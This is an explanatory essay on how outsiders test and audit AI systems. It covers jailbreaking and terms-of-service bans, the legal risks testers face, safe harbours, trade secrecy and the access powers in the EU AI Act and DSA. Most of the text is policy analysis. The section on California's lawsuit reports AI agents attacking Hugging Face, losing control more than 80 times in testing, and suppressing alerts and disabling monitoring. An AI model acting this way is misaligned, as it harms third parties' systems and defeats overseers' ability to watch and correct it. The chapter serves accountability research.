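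The test also cannot show how common a failure is in real use. Suppose a tester sends the council's assistant 1,000 questions from eligible people with savings just below £16,000, and it gives wrongly discouraging answers to 200. If one in 80 real conversations is of this kind and the assistant makes no such mistakes elsewhere, its overall failure rate is one in 400, compared with one in five in the test. But only the vendor's logs show how often residents ask such questions. Donated conversations could provide a rough estimate, but it would be biased by who chooses to donate.

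The system may also change during the test. Pandit and colleagues found that the terms of all six chatbots they examined allowed the company to change the service without notice. If a tester sent the men's applications in March and the women's in April, an update between the two could look like discrimination. Sending both halves of each pair at about the same time, in random order, prevents this mistake. But if an update occurs during the test, the result is still an average over two versions, and customers may no longer be using either of them.

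### The attempt to test health chatbots

Personalisation is harder to deal with, as Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) found when they tried to test consumer health chatbots for *Testing the Black Box*. They wanted to know whether the chatbots answered some patients differently from others, and whether they agreed with users instead of correcting them (sycophancy). They invented patients who differed in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, then turned questionnaires on attitudes to vaccination and reproduction into multi-turn conversations.

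Single factual questions were a poor test because the answers were stable from one user to the next, which hid sycophancy that emerged over a longer conversation. For example, a patient who keeps insisting that his chest pain is nothing might get a very different answer by the fifth message. Questionnaires written to measure people's attitudes also weren't designed to reveal such differences in a chatbot.

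The team could not find out which information about a user affected the answers. Possible influences included location, cookies, earlier conversations, device type and whether the user paid. The websites did not disclose which of these mattered, and the testers could not always reset a session to a clean starting point. Gorijavolu and colleagues go a little too far in concluding from this that researchers can't distinguish personalisation from random variation. A tester can run several identical profiles and measure how much their answers vary. If answers vary more between different profiles than between identical ones, something about the users probably matters. But the tester still won't know which information was responsible, or whether the "identical" profiles looked identical to the company.

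Using the API would remove many of these unknowns, but also what the team wanted to study. A chatbot's website may add a memory of past conversations, extra safety filters and software that chooses which model will answer. A woman who told the chatbot last month that she distrusts doctors might get a more agreeable answer today, and a test through the API could miss this. The gap is even wider for the council's assistant, because the vendor added its own instructions and the council's documents, which the model company's API doesn't include.

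Judging the answers was also difficult. A reply can be factually correct and still reassure someone who should see a doctor, so checking facts isn't enough. Human reviewers can notice this but may disagree with each other. An AI grader may have the same bias toward agreeable answers as the chatbot.

Finally, the chatbots changed without version numbers, which another team would need to repeat the work. Gorijavolu and colleagues compare this with a clinical trial, which has to specify the exact drug and dose. They want companies to disclose which kinds of user information can affect health answers, and to publish version numbers and records of important changes.

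The study is good evidence that these obstacles exist, but it doesn't measure how often chatbots treat patients differently. It gives no rates of sycophancy and doesn't show how much each obstacle hindered the work. The researchers also claim that no reliable independent method yet exists for testing health chatbots in ordinary use, but one team's experience can't establish that.

### Terms of service and account bans

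Terms of service, limits on message rates and bot-detection software made large-scale testing of the health chatbots harder. The terms are a contract that users accept when they open an account or start using the service. Of the six services Pandit and colleagues examined, all but Google's expressly banned reverse engineering and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards, often with specially worded prompts). All six companies could suspend or close an account for a violation, but none explained which violations would lead to which penalty. Anthropic could also "degrade" the service, but did not explain what this meant. A tester with a degraded account might unknowingly measure a worse product than other customers get.

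The terms can also restrict researchers who aren't trying to break anything. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared five providers' rules as of November 2025. OpenAI required its approval for national security uses but gave no direct link for requesting it. Anthropic banned systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which could rule out some research on happiness or loneliness. Three of the five had rules against passing a chatbot off as a person, which some psychology experiments depend on doing. Davidson and colleagues studied only the documents, and say that interviews with researchers would be needed to confirm the effects.

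The most realistic risk for a tester is losing their account. Longpre and colleagues know of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one of the paper's co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, after he reported that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". A suspension can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions and stop their other projects, and the company may also block their credit card and email address. Longpre and colleagues withhold the details of most cases to protect the people involved, so readers can't check those cases or estimate how common suspensions are.

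AI developers are much less likely to sue over a breach of their terms than to suspend the account. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no developer had sought damages or a court order for a breach. They also doubt that courts would enforce many of the terms.

They first argue that an AI company may have no copyright to license in its model's weights or output, and so may have to rely on its contract with the user. A software company can attach conditions to its programs because copyright lets it refuse permission to copy them. But current US law generally doesn't protect text or images that a model produces without a human author, and it may not protect the model's weights either.

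Federal copyright law may override a company's claim that a tester broke its contract, because it overrides some state-law claims that would give a company rights similar to copyright. US courts disagree about when this applies to contracts. The contract also can't bind anyone who never agreed to it, such as a statistician who receives the model's answers from the tester. Even if it sues the tester, the company might struggle to prove it lost money. A company that trained its models on other people's websites may also not want a court to rule that a website's terms are binding.

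This argument is strongest against terms that bar competitors from training models on a chatbot's answers, and weaker against a ban on jailbreaking, which has less to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley think narrow rules on responsible use could be enforceable, so a tester can't assume that the terms most likely to affect her are void.

Even an unenforceable term can discourage research, because a researcher may not be able to afford to challenge it in court. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened researchers who published results the companies disliked, accusing them of copying a model by training on its answers. In discussions among Longpre and colleagues and others in the field, researchers described choosing milder tests or sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone the risk had already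 deterred, so it can't show how much research never happened. The two papers are not fully independent, because Henderson is an author of both.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, allows criminal charges and civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or who "exceed authorized access". For years, many courts held that people exceeded their access if they used a website in a way its owner had forbidden. A researcher who set up a fake profile to test a job site could therefore have been committing a crime.

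Two decisions greatly reduced that risk. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers who planned to use fictitious profiles to test job websites for discrimination challenged the law before they began. A federal judge in Washington, DC, concluded that breaking a website's terms was not in itself a crime under the act. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access only if they enter a part of the computer that is off limits to them. The officer had permission to use the database, so he did not violate the act by misusing it. The court left open whether a written rule is enough to make part of a computer off limits or a technical barrier is needed.

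A tester who sends matched queries from an ordinary account therefore faces little risk under this law. The risk is much greater if she bypasses a login or uses someone else's password. The risk of opening a new account after a ban is less clear, because the company has told her she may no longer use the service.

Legal scholars also disagree about jailbreaking. Some argue that a user who gets past a refusal the developer trained into the model may be entering a closed area. Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch, since the user only asks questions and gets answers. Their reading of *Van Buren* seems better, but they cite no court ruling that settles the question.

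Outside testers can still be accused of hacking, even though most of the legal risk has gone. Longpre and colleagues recount that in 2024 OpenAI claimed The New York Times had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for the newspaper's copyright case against it. OpenAI made the claim in its defense and was not suing under anti-hacking law, but a small research group might still take the accusation as a warning.

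Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover tests for bias, because bias isn't a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

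### Section 1201 and the exemption that researchers did not get

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. AI researchers worried that a court might treat a model's safeguards as such a measure. The Librarian of Congress considers exemptions every three years, and the researchers asked for one that would cover their work. The Justice Department also called for specific protections, but the Librarian refused the exemption in 2024.

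The reasons for the refusal mostly favored researchers. The Copyright Office, which advises the Librarian, concluded that three common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests. The Office therefore saw no need to exempt them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that had asked for this clarification, was pleased with it.

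Henderson and Lemley reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Users can get past some safeguards just by putting a request in the past tense, which makes it hard to argue that the safeguards control access to anything. To sue under section 1201, a developer might also have to claim that its model contains copyrighted works, and a company that authors are already suing for copying their books would have good reason to avoid that claim.

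Researchers still face some legal risk. One who broke the encryption on a hiring app to check it for bias could still violate section 1201, because the existing protection covers only security research. Because the Copyright Office's opinion is not a court judgment, a company could also ask a judge to read the law differently. An exemption would have given researchers a firmer defence, but the next round of decisions on exemptions isn't due until 2027. Until then, a researcher who receives a threatening letter can quote the Office's reasoning in her reply, though this helps only if she knows about it and is willing to risk a court case.

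Companies may also claim that testing exposes their trade secrets, although US federal law doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper way of learning them.

### Unfair terms in the EU

Consumers in the EU can challenge the contract itself. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides. Pandit and colleagues argue that chatbot terms may fail this test, partly because they make users solely responsible for the model's answers without telling them how to control those answers. Some terms also ban reverse engineering except where the law allows it, leaving users to work out when it does. These are academic arguments rather than rulings, and Pandit and colleagues are asking consumer authorities to investigate.

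The directive protects people acting outside their trade or profession, so a resident who checks the council's assistant for her own benefit could rely on it. A journalist or university researcher who tests the same assistant for work probably could not. EU law also requires some online platforms to give researchers access to data, but Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear whether that duty covers language models.

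Researchers who compare services from several countries also accept contracts with different rules on where disputes are heard. DeepSeek's terms apply Chinese law wherever the user lives and send disputes to Hangzhou, while xAI's send them to Texas. A European researcher who tests both services might therefore have to resolve disputes in both China and the United States.

### The proposal for a safe harbour

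Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise in advance not to punish good-faith research. They propose separate commitments on lawsuits and account closures, because a company that agrees not to sue a researcher could still close her account.

The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

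The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, offer an open appeals process and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to limit research merely because the results might hurt its business.

In return, researchers would have to limit their tests to the systems that the rules cover, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days so that the company could fix the flaws. If they came across other people's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

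Companies may worry that criminals could use these promises as cover. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon, for example, might claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what the person had done, which a court could examine afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would lose the protection.

That reply is more convincing for lawsuits than for account bans. A court can take months to examine someone's behaviour, but a company may have to decide within minutes whether to block an account, and a researcher's jailbreak looks just like a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two apart is the main difficulty. They propose, among other solutions, that universities or non-profits approve researchers beforehand. Each organisation would give its researchers access through its own API keys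 and be responsible for any misuse the company traced to them.

Approval in advance would make misuse easier to trace, but it could make some tests unreliable, because a company that knows which accounts belong to researchers could treat those accounts differently from other customers' accounts. The keys would also give access to the API, which the health chatbot team found was no substitute for the product. The second solution, a fair appeals process after a suspension, would be slower but more useful for such studies.

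A company's promise also can't protect anyone from prosecution, and in some places it is a crime to make a model produce certain images, even for a test. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend that governments issue guidance on such tests and, where appropriate, create safe harbours of their own.

### What companies have adopted

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour for security researchers to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat unclear. The safe harbours that Meta and Anthropic had at the time covered only traditional security flaws, and each company reserved the right to decide by itself whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

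More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting a safe harbour. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. That brief shares several authors with the original proposal and drew on the same review of company policies, so it isn't an independent check on progress.

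The most concrete step since then came from outside the AI developers. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. It covers research into unwanted outputs and ways round safeguards as well as security flaws. Customers who adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it and partly exempt it from their terms. They also promise to support researchers if a third party sues them over authorised work.

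HackerOne's framework fixes one weakness of the older policies by preventing an organisation from deciding on its own that a researcher acted in bad faith, and from withdrawing the protection afterwards. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne tells them to look to common practice in security research, but it doesn't say who makes the final decision.

HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but customers have to opt in to the one for AI research. Its announcement of the AI safe harbour names Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but doesn't name any that have adopted it. The commitments described there don't include keeping researchers' accounts open. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their research programmes, and OpenAI chooses its outside testers through an application process.

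Davidson and colleagues propose something broader, a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms of every service. It would cover psychologists and social scientists as well as people looking for flaws, if their work had ethical oversight. They suggest modelling it on the licences that universities already use for commercial software and datasets.

Any such promise covers only the company that makes it, and HackerOne's framework applies only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If the hotel chain adopted it, a tester could send fictitious applications without fear that the chain would sue her. But the vendor that owns the hiring agent or the company that built the underlying model could still object and block the tests. She would need a promise from each of them as well, and as an outsider she may not be able to find out who they are.

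## Trade secrecy and the legal powers that override it

An outside tester would see only what the hotel chain's hiring agent did with her applications, even if every company involved promised not to sue her. She couldn't see the vendor's standing instructions, its test results or the model's weights, which companies often treat as trade secrets.

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, a trade secret is information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. US law uses a similar definition. A company doesn't have to register a trade secret, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. No official checks whether information qualifies until somebody disputes it, so a vendor can claim trade secrecy for a table of error rates as easily as for its source code.

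Trade secrecy can keep information even from the organisation that paid for the system. A council that buys a benefits assistant usually buys only the right to use it. The vendor can refuse to provide test results or logs, or to allow an inspection, unless the contract requires it to. A confidentiality clause may also stop the council from publishing what it receives. Freedom-of-information laws in the UK and the US have exemptions for trade secrets. A resident who asks the council how often its assistant is wrong might therefore get no answer, either because the council can't release the figure or because it never had it.

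### Secrecy in three court cases

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence. The trial judge had read a report that included scores rating Loomis a high risk. They came from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending whose fairness ProPublica later disputed. Its developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how much each factor counted toward the scores.

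Loomis argued that this denied him due process because he couldn't challenge the accuracy of the scores. The court disagreed, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records behind them, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also required future reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges about the tool's limits, including its secrecy. But a defendant who checks the inputs can find a wrong date of birth but not a badly chosen weight, and a general warning doesn't help a judge work out whether a particular score is wrong.

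In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the police force lacked information about the facial recognition software it was using to scan crowds and compare faces with a watchlist. British public authorities have a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes, so the force needed to know whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. The supplier cited commercial confidentiality and would not give details of the faces it had used for training. The force couldn't use its own records to check for such a difference either, because the system automatically deleted the faces of people who didn't match the watchlist.

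The Court of Appeal found the supplier's position understandable but held that the force had still broken its equality duty, which it could not delegate. The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased, though the court did not find that it was. The ruling gives public bodies a strong reason to negotiate access to a supplier's data before they sign a contract. It gives them no right to that data, and a council that has already signed may have little to bargain with.

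The EU Court of Justice went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found the customer's credit too weak. The customer relied on the GDPR, which gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The court held that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. Handing over a formula isn't enough, but a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

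If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

The applicant whom the hotel chain's agent rejected could cite this ruling, but the chain might reply that a recruiter made the decision. He would then need evidence of how much the recruiter relied on the agent's list, such as the record showing that she approved it after four seconds. Even if he won, he would get an explanation only of his own rejection, and would not learn whether the agent rejected other people who had taken time off to care for children.

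### Companies' reasons for secrecy

A competitor that saw a vendor's instructions and training examples could copy years of work. Job applicants who knew how a screening tool scores CVs could rewrite theirs to suit it, and fraudsters could learn which transactions a bank's software ignores. Details of a chatbot's safeguards would help people get round them. Training data may also contain personal information, or material that another company supplied in confidence.

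These are good reasons for withholding some information from some people. A competitor could learn a lot from source code but very little from a table comparing error rates for men and women. Applicants can't exploit a scoring rule that only an inspector has read. Companies can also use secrecy to hide faults that would embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits, and outsiders can't tell a company's motive without seeing the information.

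One compromise is to show the secret to officials who must keep it confidential. *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025) calls this "qualified transparency" and examines the powers the AI Act gives oversight bodies to obtain this kind of access. The secret keeps its commercial value, but the public has to trust that the officials have the time and skill to find what matters.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

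Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* sets out. This duty doesn't depend on a complaint or an accident. The article mentions deployers as a possible source of data, so the hiring agent's vendor could ask the hotel chain what happened to the people the agent shortlisted. The results go to the vendor, and applicants and researchers get nothing directly from Article 72, but an authority can later ask for the records.

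That authority's powers come from Article 74. Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, and the Act extends their work to AI. A financial supervisor normally does this job for banks' systems, and a data-protection authority typically does it for police systems. The provider of a high-risk system must give the authority full access to its documentation and to the data sets it used for training, validation and testing. The authority can ask for access without suspecting a breach, but only to what it needs to do its job.

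Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must give reasons, show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have found that tests and audits based on the provider's documents and data were not enough. For the hiring agent, even the code might be of little use, because it would show how the vendor's software calls the language model, while the model's behaviour depends mainly on weights that another company holds.

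Article 74 also lets authorities use some of their ordinary product-inspection powers remotely. Under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, these include obtaining a product under a false identity and reverse-engineering it. Officials can therefore legally do what most of the chatbot terms in the previous section forbid researchers to do. Article 21 lets authorities request the logs a provider controls.

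The information the authority obtains is confidential. The rejected applicant can complain to the authority, but Article 74 doesn't entitle him to see the vendor's files. The authority may also find few files to inspect until the postponed duties for hiring systems take effect.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect a provider's premises and interview people there. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions to the Office's oversight, including certain high-risk systems and those used by police and courts. A national authority still supervises the hotel chain's agent because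 the vendor built it on someone else's model. If the model caused the unfair rejections, two authorities might each hold part of the evidence.

### Access to the models themselves

The Commission has two main powers over general-purpose models, which companies can adapt to many tasks. One, under Article 91, lets it ask a provider for the documents the Act requires and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The Commission's panel of independent scientists can also prompt a request, but members of the public can't make one.

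Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get the same access as the company's employees, including to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. They may also get permission to change the system's state while using it.

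The Commission can order the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. This makes it harder for the provider to treat them differently from customers. It also means the provider may have no record of the evaluators' access, even though they are among the few people able to watch a model closely.

The Commission can have outside experts carry out these tests, but it must consider whether they share owners, staff or funding with a provider and whether they had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep business secrets confidential, so a university researcher could learn a great deal about a model but be unable to publish most of it. The regulation lists ways of examining the model and its infrastructure but doesn't mention users' conversations, so the Office may still have to ask the company what happens in real use.

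It is unclear whether the AI Office can handle the answers it receives. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its full powers took effect. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on companies' own results, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

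### The requests of August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first information requests later that month. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August and notes that they bore the title "Simple request for information". ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.)

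Where the AI Office supervises an AI system, a company can ignore a "simple" request, but it risks a fine if it answers and misleads the Office. Mondaq mentions no such freedom for requests about models, which it calls legally binding. It reports that a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. A model provider would therefore take a considerable risk by ignoring a request because it was called "simple".

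Some of the questions concerned safety, security, independent testing and how providers monitor their models after release, and others concerned copyright and training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests on the two subjects combined. Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests alone, so it's unclear how many companies had to answer questions about monitoring.

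By October the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It had not named the companies that received requests, and a request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach of the law. The requests are good evidence that the Commission will use its new power, but they don't yet show whether the companies gave useful answers. The hospitals, councils and employers that depend on these models have no general right to read those answers.

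### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, lets researchers as well as regulators obtain information from platforms and search engines. It applies to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Regulators can demand data to check compliance and require a company to explain how its algorithms work.

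Researchers at universities and non-profit groups can ask a company directly for data that is already public on its service, such as posts and their view counts. For internal data, researchers must belong to a research organisation and apply to a national regulator, which sends the company a formal request if it approves them. The project must study systemic risks in the EU or how well the company reduces them, and the researchers must publish their results free of charge.

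Under Article 40, a company has 15 days to object that a request for internal data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. If it objects, it must suggest other data or another way to provide access, and the regulator decides. The supplier in *Bridges* could refuse without offering an alternative.

Internal data became available only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Access to public data has a longer record, but a poor one. In February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X to give the campaign group Democracy Reporting International data for a study of Germany's federal election. X contested the order, and the election took place later that month. In October 2025, the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data.

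In December 2025, two years after opening the case, the Commission fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers, using misleading "verified" badges and keeping a poor advertising archive. X's terms had barred researchers from collecting public data automatically, and its application process had created further obstacles. X has challenged the fine in court. The fine shows that researchers' right to data can be enforced, but two years is too long to wait for a researcher studying an election.

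An AI assistant can fall under Article 40 if it is part of a designated service. In January 2026 the Commission began a DSA investigation into X's use of the chatbot Grok. The status of stand-alone assistants is less clear. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation, but in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. Designation would provide a way to obtain internal data, though the most useful data would be private conversations, which need far more protection than public posts. The DSA would almost certainly not cover a hotel chain's hiring agent.

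### Agency orders and lawsuits in the United States

US authorities rely mostly on powers older than modern AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can order companies to answer questions for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers. The FTC can publish what it learns but must leave out trade secrets, and parents and researchers have no right to the companies' full answers.

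State attorneys general can investigate possible breaches of their own states' consumer laws. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A public demand doesn't by itself force a company to answer. Alabama then used its legal power to compel answers by issuing a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). If a company objects or sends very little, the state may have to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

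Private individuals can get a company's internal information by suing it. In discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. Job applicants suing Workday, which sells recruitment software, got a court order in July 2025 requiring the company to list the employers that had turned on certain AI features. The applicants could not have compiled that list themselves, because employers don't always tell applicants which software screens them.

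To get discovery, a claimant must know enough to start a case, pay for it and usually survive an attempt to have it dismissed. Judges can also issue protective orders that let lawyers and experts read trade secrets but forbid them to show anyone else. OpenAI handed over 20 million ChatGPT conversations under such an order in the newspapers' copyright case, and the public can't read them. If the parties settle, much of the evidence may never become public.

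### California's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit can also reveal facts before discovery begins, because the complaint is usually public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed the company. He sued it in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. This was the first state lawsuit over the attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

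The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. California claims this is more than the company has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta's office apparently learned the number through its investigation, and the lawsuit made it public.

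Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are losses of control reported by OpenAI, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Without a definition of losing control and the total number of tests, nobody can calculate a rate or compare OpenAI with other developers. Bonta's office also complains that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

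The state claims that its subpoenas produced little. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint, via CyberScoop, as describing "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, a state with subpoena power got little more than anyone could find online. OpenAI might dispute this account, and no court has yet ruled on it.

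Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, and of creating a public nuisance. Inadequate monitoring is central to the case. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

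OpenAI replies that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. In the statements quoted by news organisations, OpenAI doesn't address the figure of 80. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed intrusions by their own systems. These disclosures support OpenAI's point that the problem is not unique to it, but they don't rebut the claim that OpenAI withheld information.

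If the case reaches discovery, the state can ask for the records behind the 80 incidents, but those records concern tests rather than public use. Eight other states have sued over ChatGPT's effects on users, and their lawsuits may reveal more about a deployed system, including what OpenAI knew about harmful conversations and when.

The table sets out who can use each power and whom it leaves without access.

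| Power | Trigger | Who can use it | What they can get | Who stays excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to an explanation | An automated decision with serious effects | The person concerned | How the system used their data | Anyone studying a pattern across many people |
| AI Act, Article 72 | A high-risk system on the market | The provider | Performance data, some of it from deployers | Affected people, researchers |
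| AI Act, Article 74 | An authority's need to check a high-risk system | National authorities | Documents and data sets; source code as a last resort | Affected people, researchers, usually the deployer |
| AI Act, Article 91 | A need to check a model provider's compliance | The Commission | Documents and written answers | The public, companies that build on the model |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk | The AI Office and its appointed experts | The model, possibly with employee-level access | Other researchers; the experts can't publish secrets |
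| DSA, Article 40 | A compliance check or an eligible research project | Regulators and qualifying researchers | Public data; internal data after approval | Anyone studying a service the Commission has not designated |
| FTC study order | A decision by the FTC to study an industry | The FTC | Detailed answers from companies | The public, except for what the FTC publishes |
| State subpoena | An investigation under state law | The attorney general | Documents and answers, if the company complies or a court forces it to | The public, until the state sues or publishes |
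| Court discovery | A lawsuit that gets far enough | The parties and their experts | Relevant records and sworn testimony | People who can't afford to sue, and anyone a protective order shuts out |

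## Auditors inside the company: access, pay and the right to publish

Companies sometimes give outsiders access without an order from a regulator or a court. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let evaluators from other organisations work inside the company. These evaluators can see records that no outside tester sees, but each company negotiated what they could examine and publish.

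### Where an audit can fail

An audit needs a standard to measure against, a scope, access to the relevant material and evidence for its findings. Someone also has to pay for it, decide what to publish and act on the result. A weakness in any of these limits what readers can conclude from the findings.

Suppose the vendor of the hotel chain's hiring agent hires an auditor to check whether the agent treats women fairly. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a group's selection rate in hiring as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the agent shortlists 50% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 90% and the agent passes. The same agent would fail a standard that forbids names from affecting the result if matched applications showed that names caused the gap. As in the COMPAS dispute, both findings could be accurate, so a reader who sees only "passed" learns very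 little about whether the agent treats women fairly.

An audit's scope sets which jobs, places and dates its finding covers, so an audit of managers' jobs doesn't apply to cleaners' jobs. The auditor's access determines which kinds of fault she could find. With only the final shortlists, she could compare selection rates but couldn't tell whether the agent had misread some applicants' CVs. Even with the CVs, her evidence might be poor if she read only 20.

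When a vendor pays its auditors and chooses which reports to publish, the published results can be misleading even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the agent has a real fault and each auditor has a 40% chance of finding it. If the vendor hires three auditors who work independently, the chance that at least one misses the fault is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The vendor will therefore almost always have a report it can publish that doesn't mention the fault.

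Finally, someone has to act on the finding. If the report goes only to the vendor, the vendor may fix the agent, but the hotel chain won't know to reconsider the women it has already rejected.

### What each level of access can establish

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, published in January 2026, proposes three levels of access for outsiders who test whether a model could do serious harm. "Black-box" access, the lowest level, lets testers query the model but gives them little other information about it. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of how the model works and substantial information about it. "White-box" access lets testers examine the model's internals and gives them comprehensive information. The paper considers the time allowed for testing separately, since a short deadline can prevent testers from making full use of good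 access.

An auditor with black-box access can prove that a failure happens by producing one, but if she finds none, she may not have asked the right question. Any outside tester is in roughly the same position, although an invited auditor doesn't have to worry about being banned.

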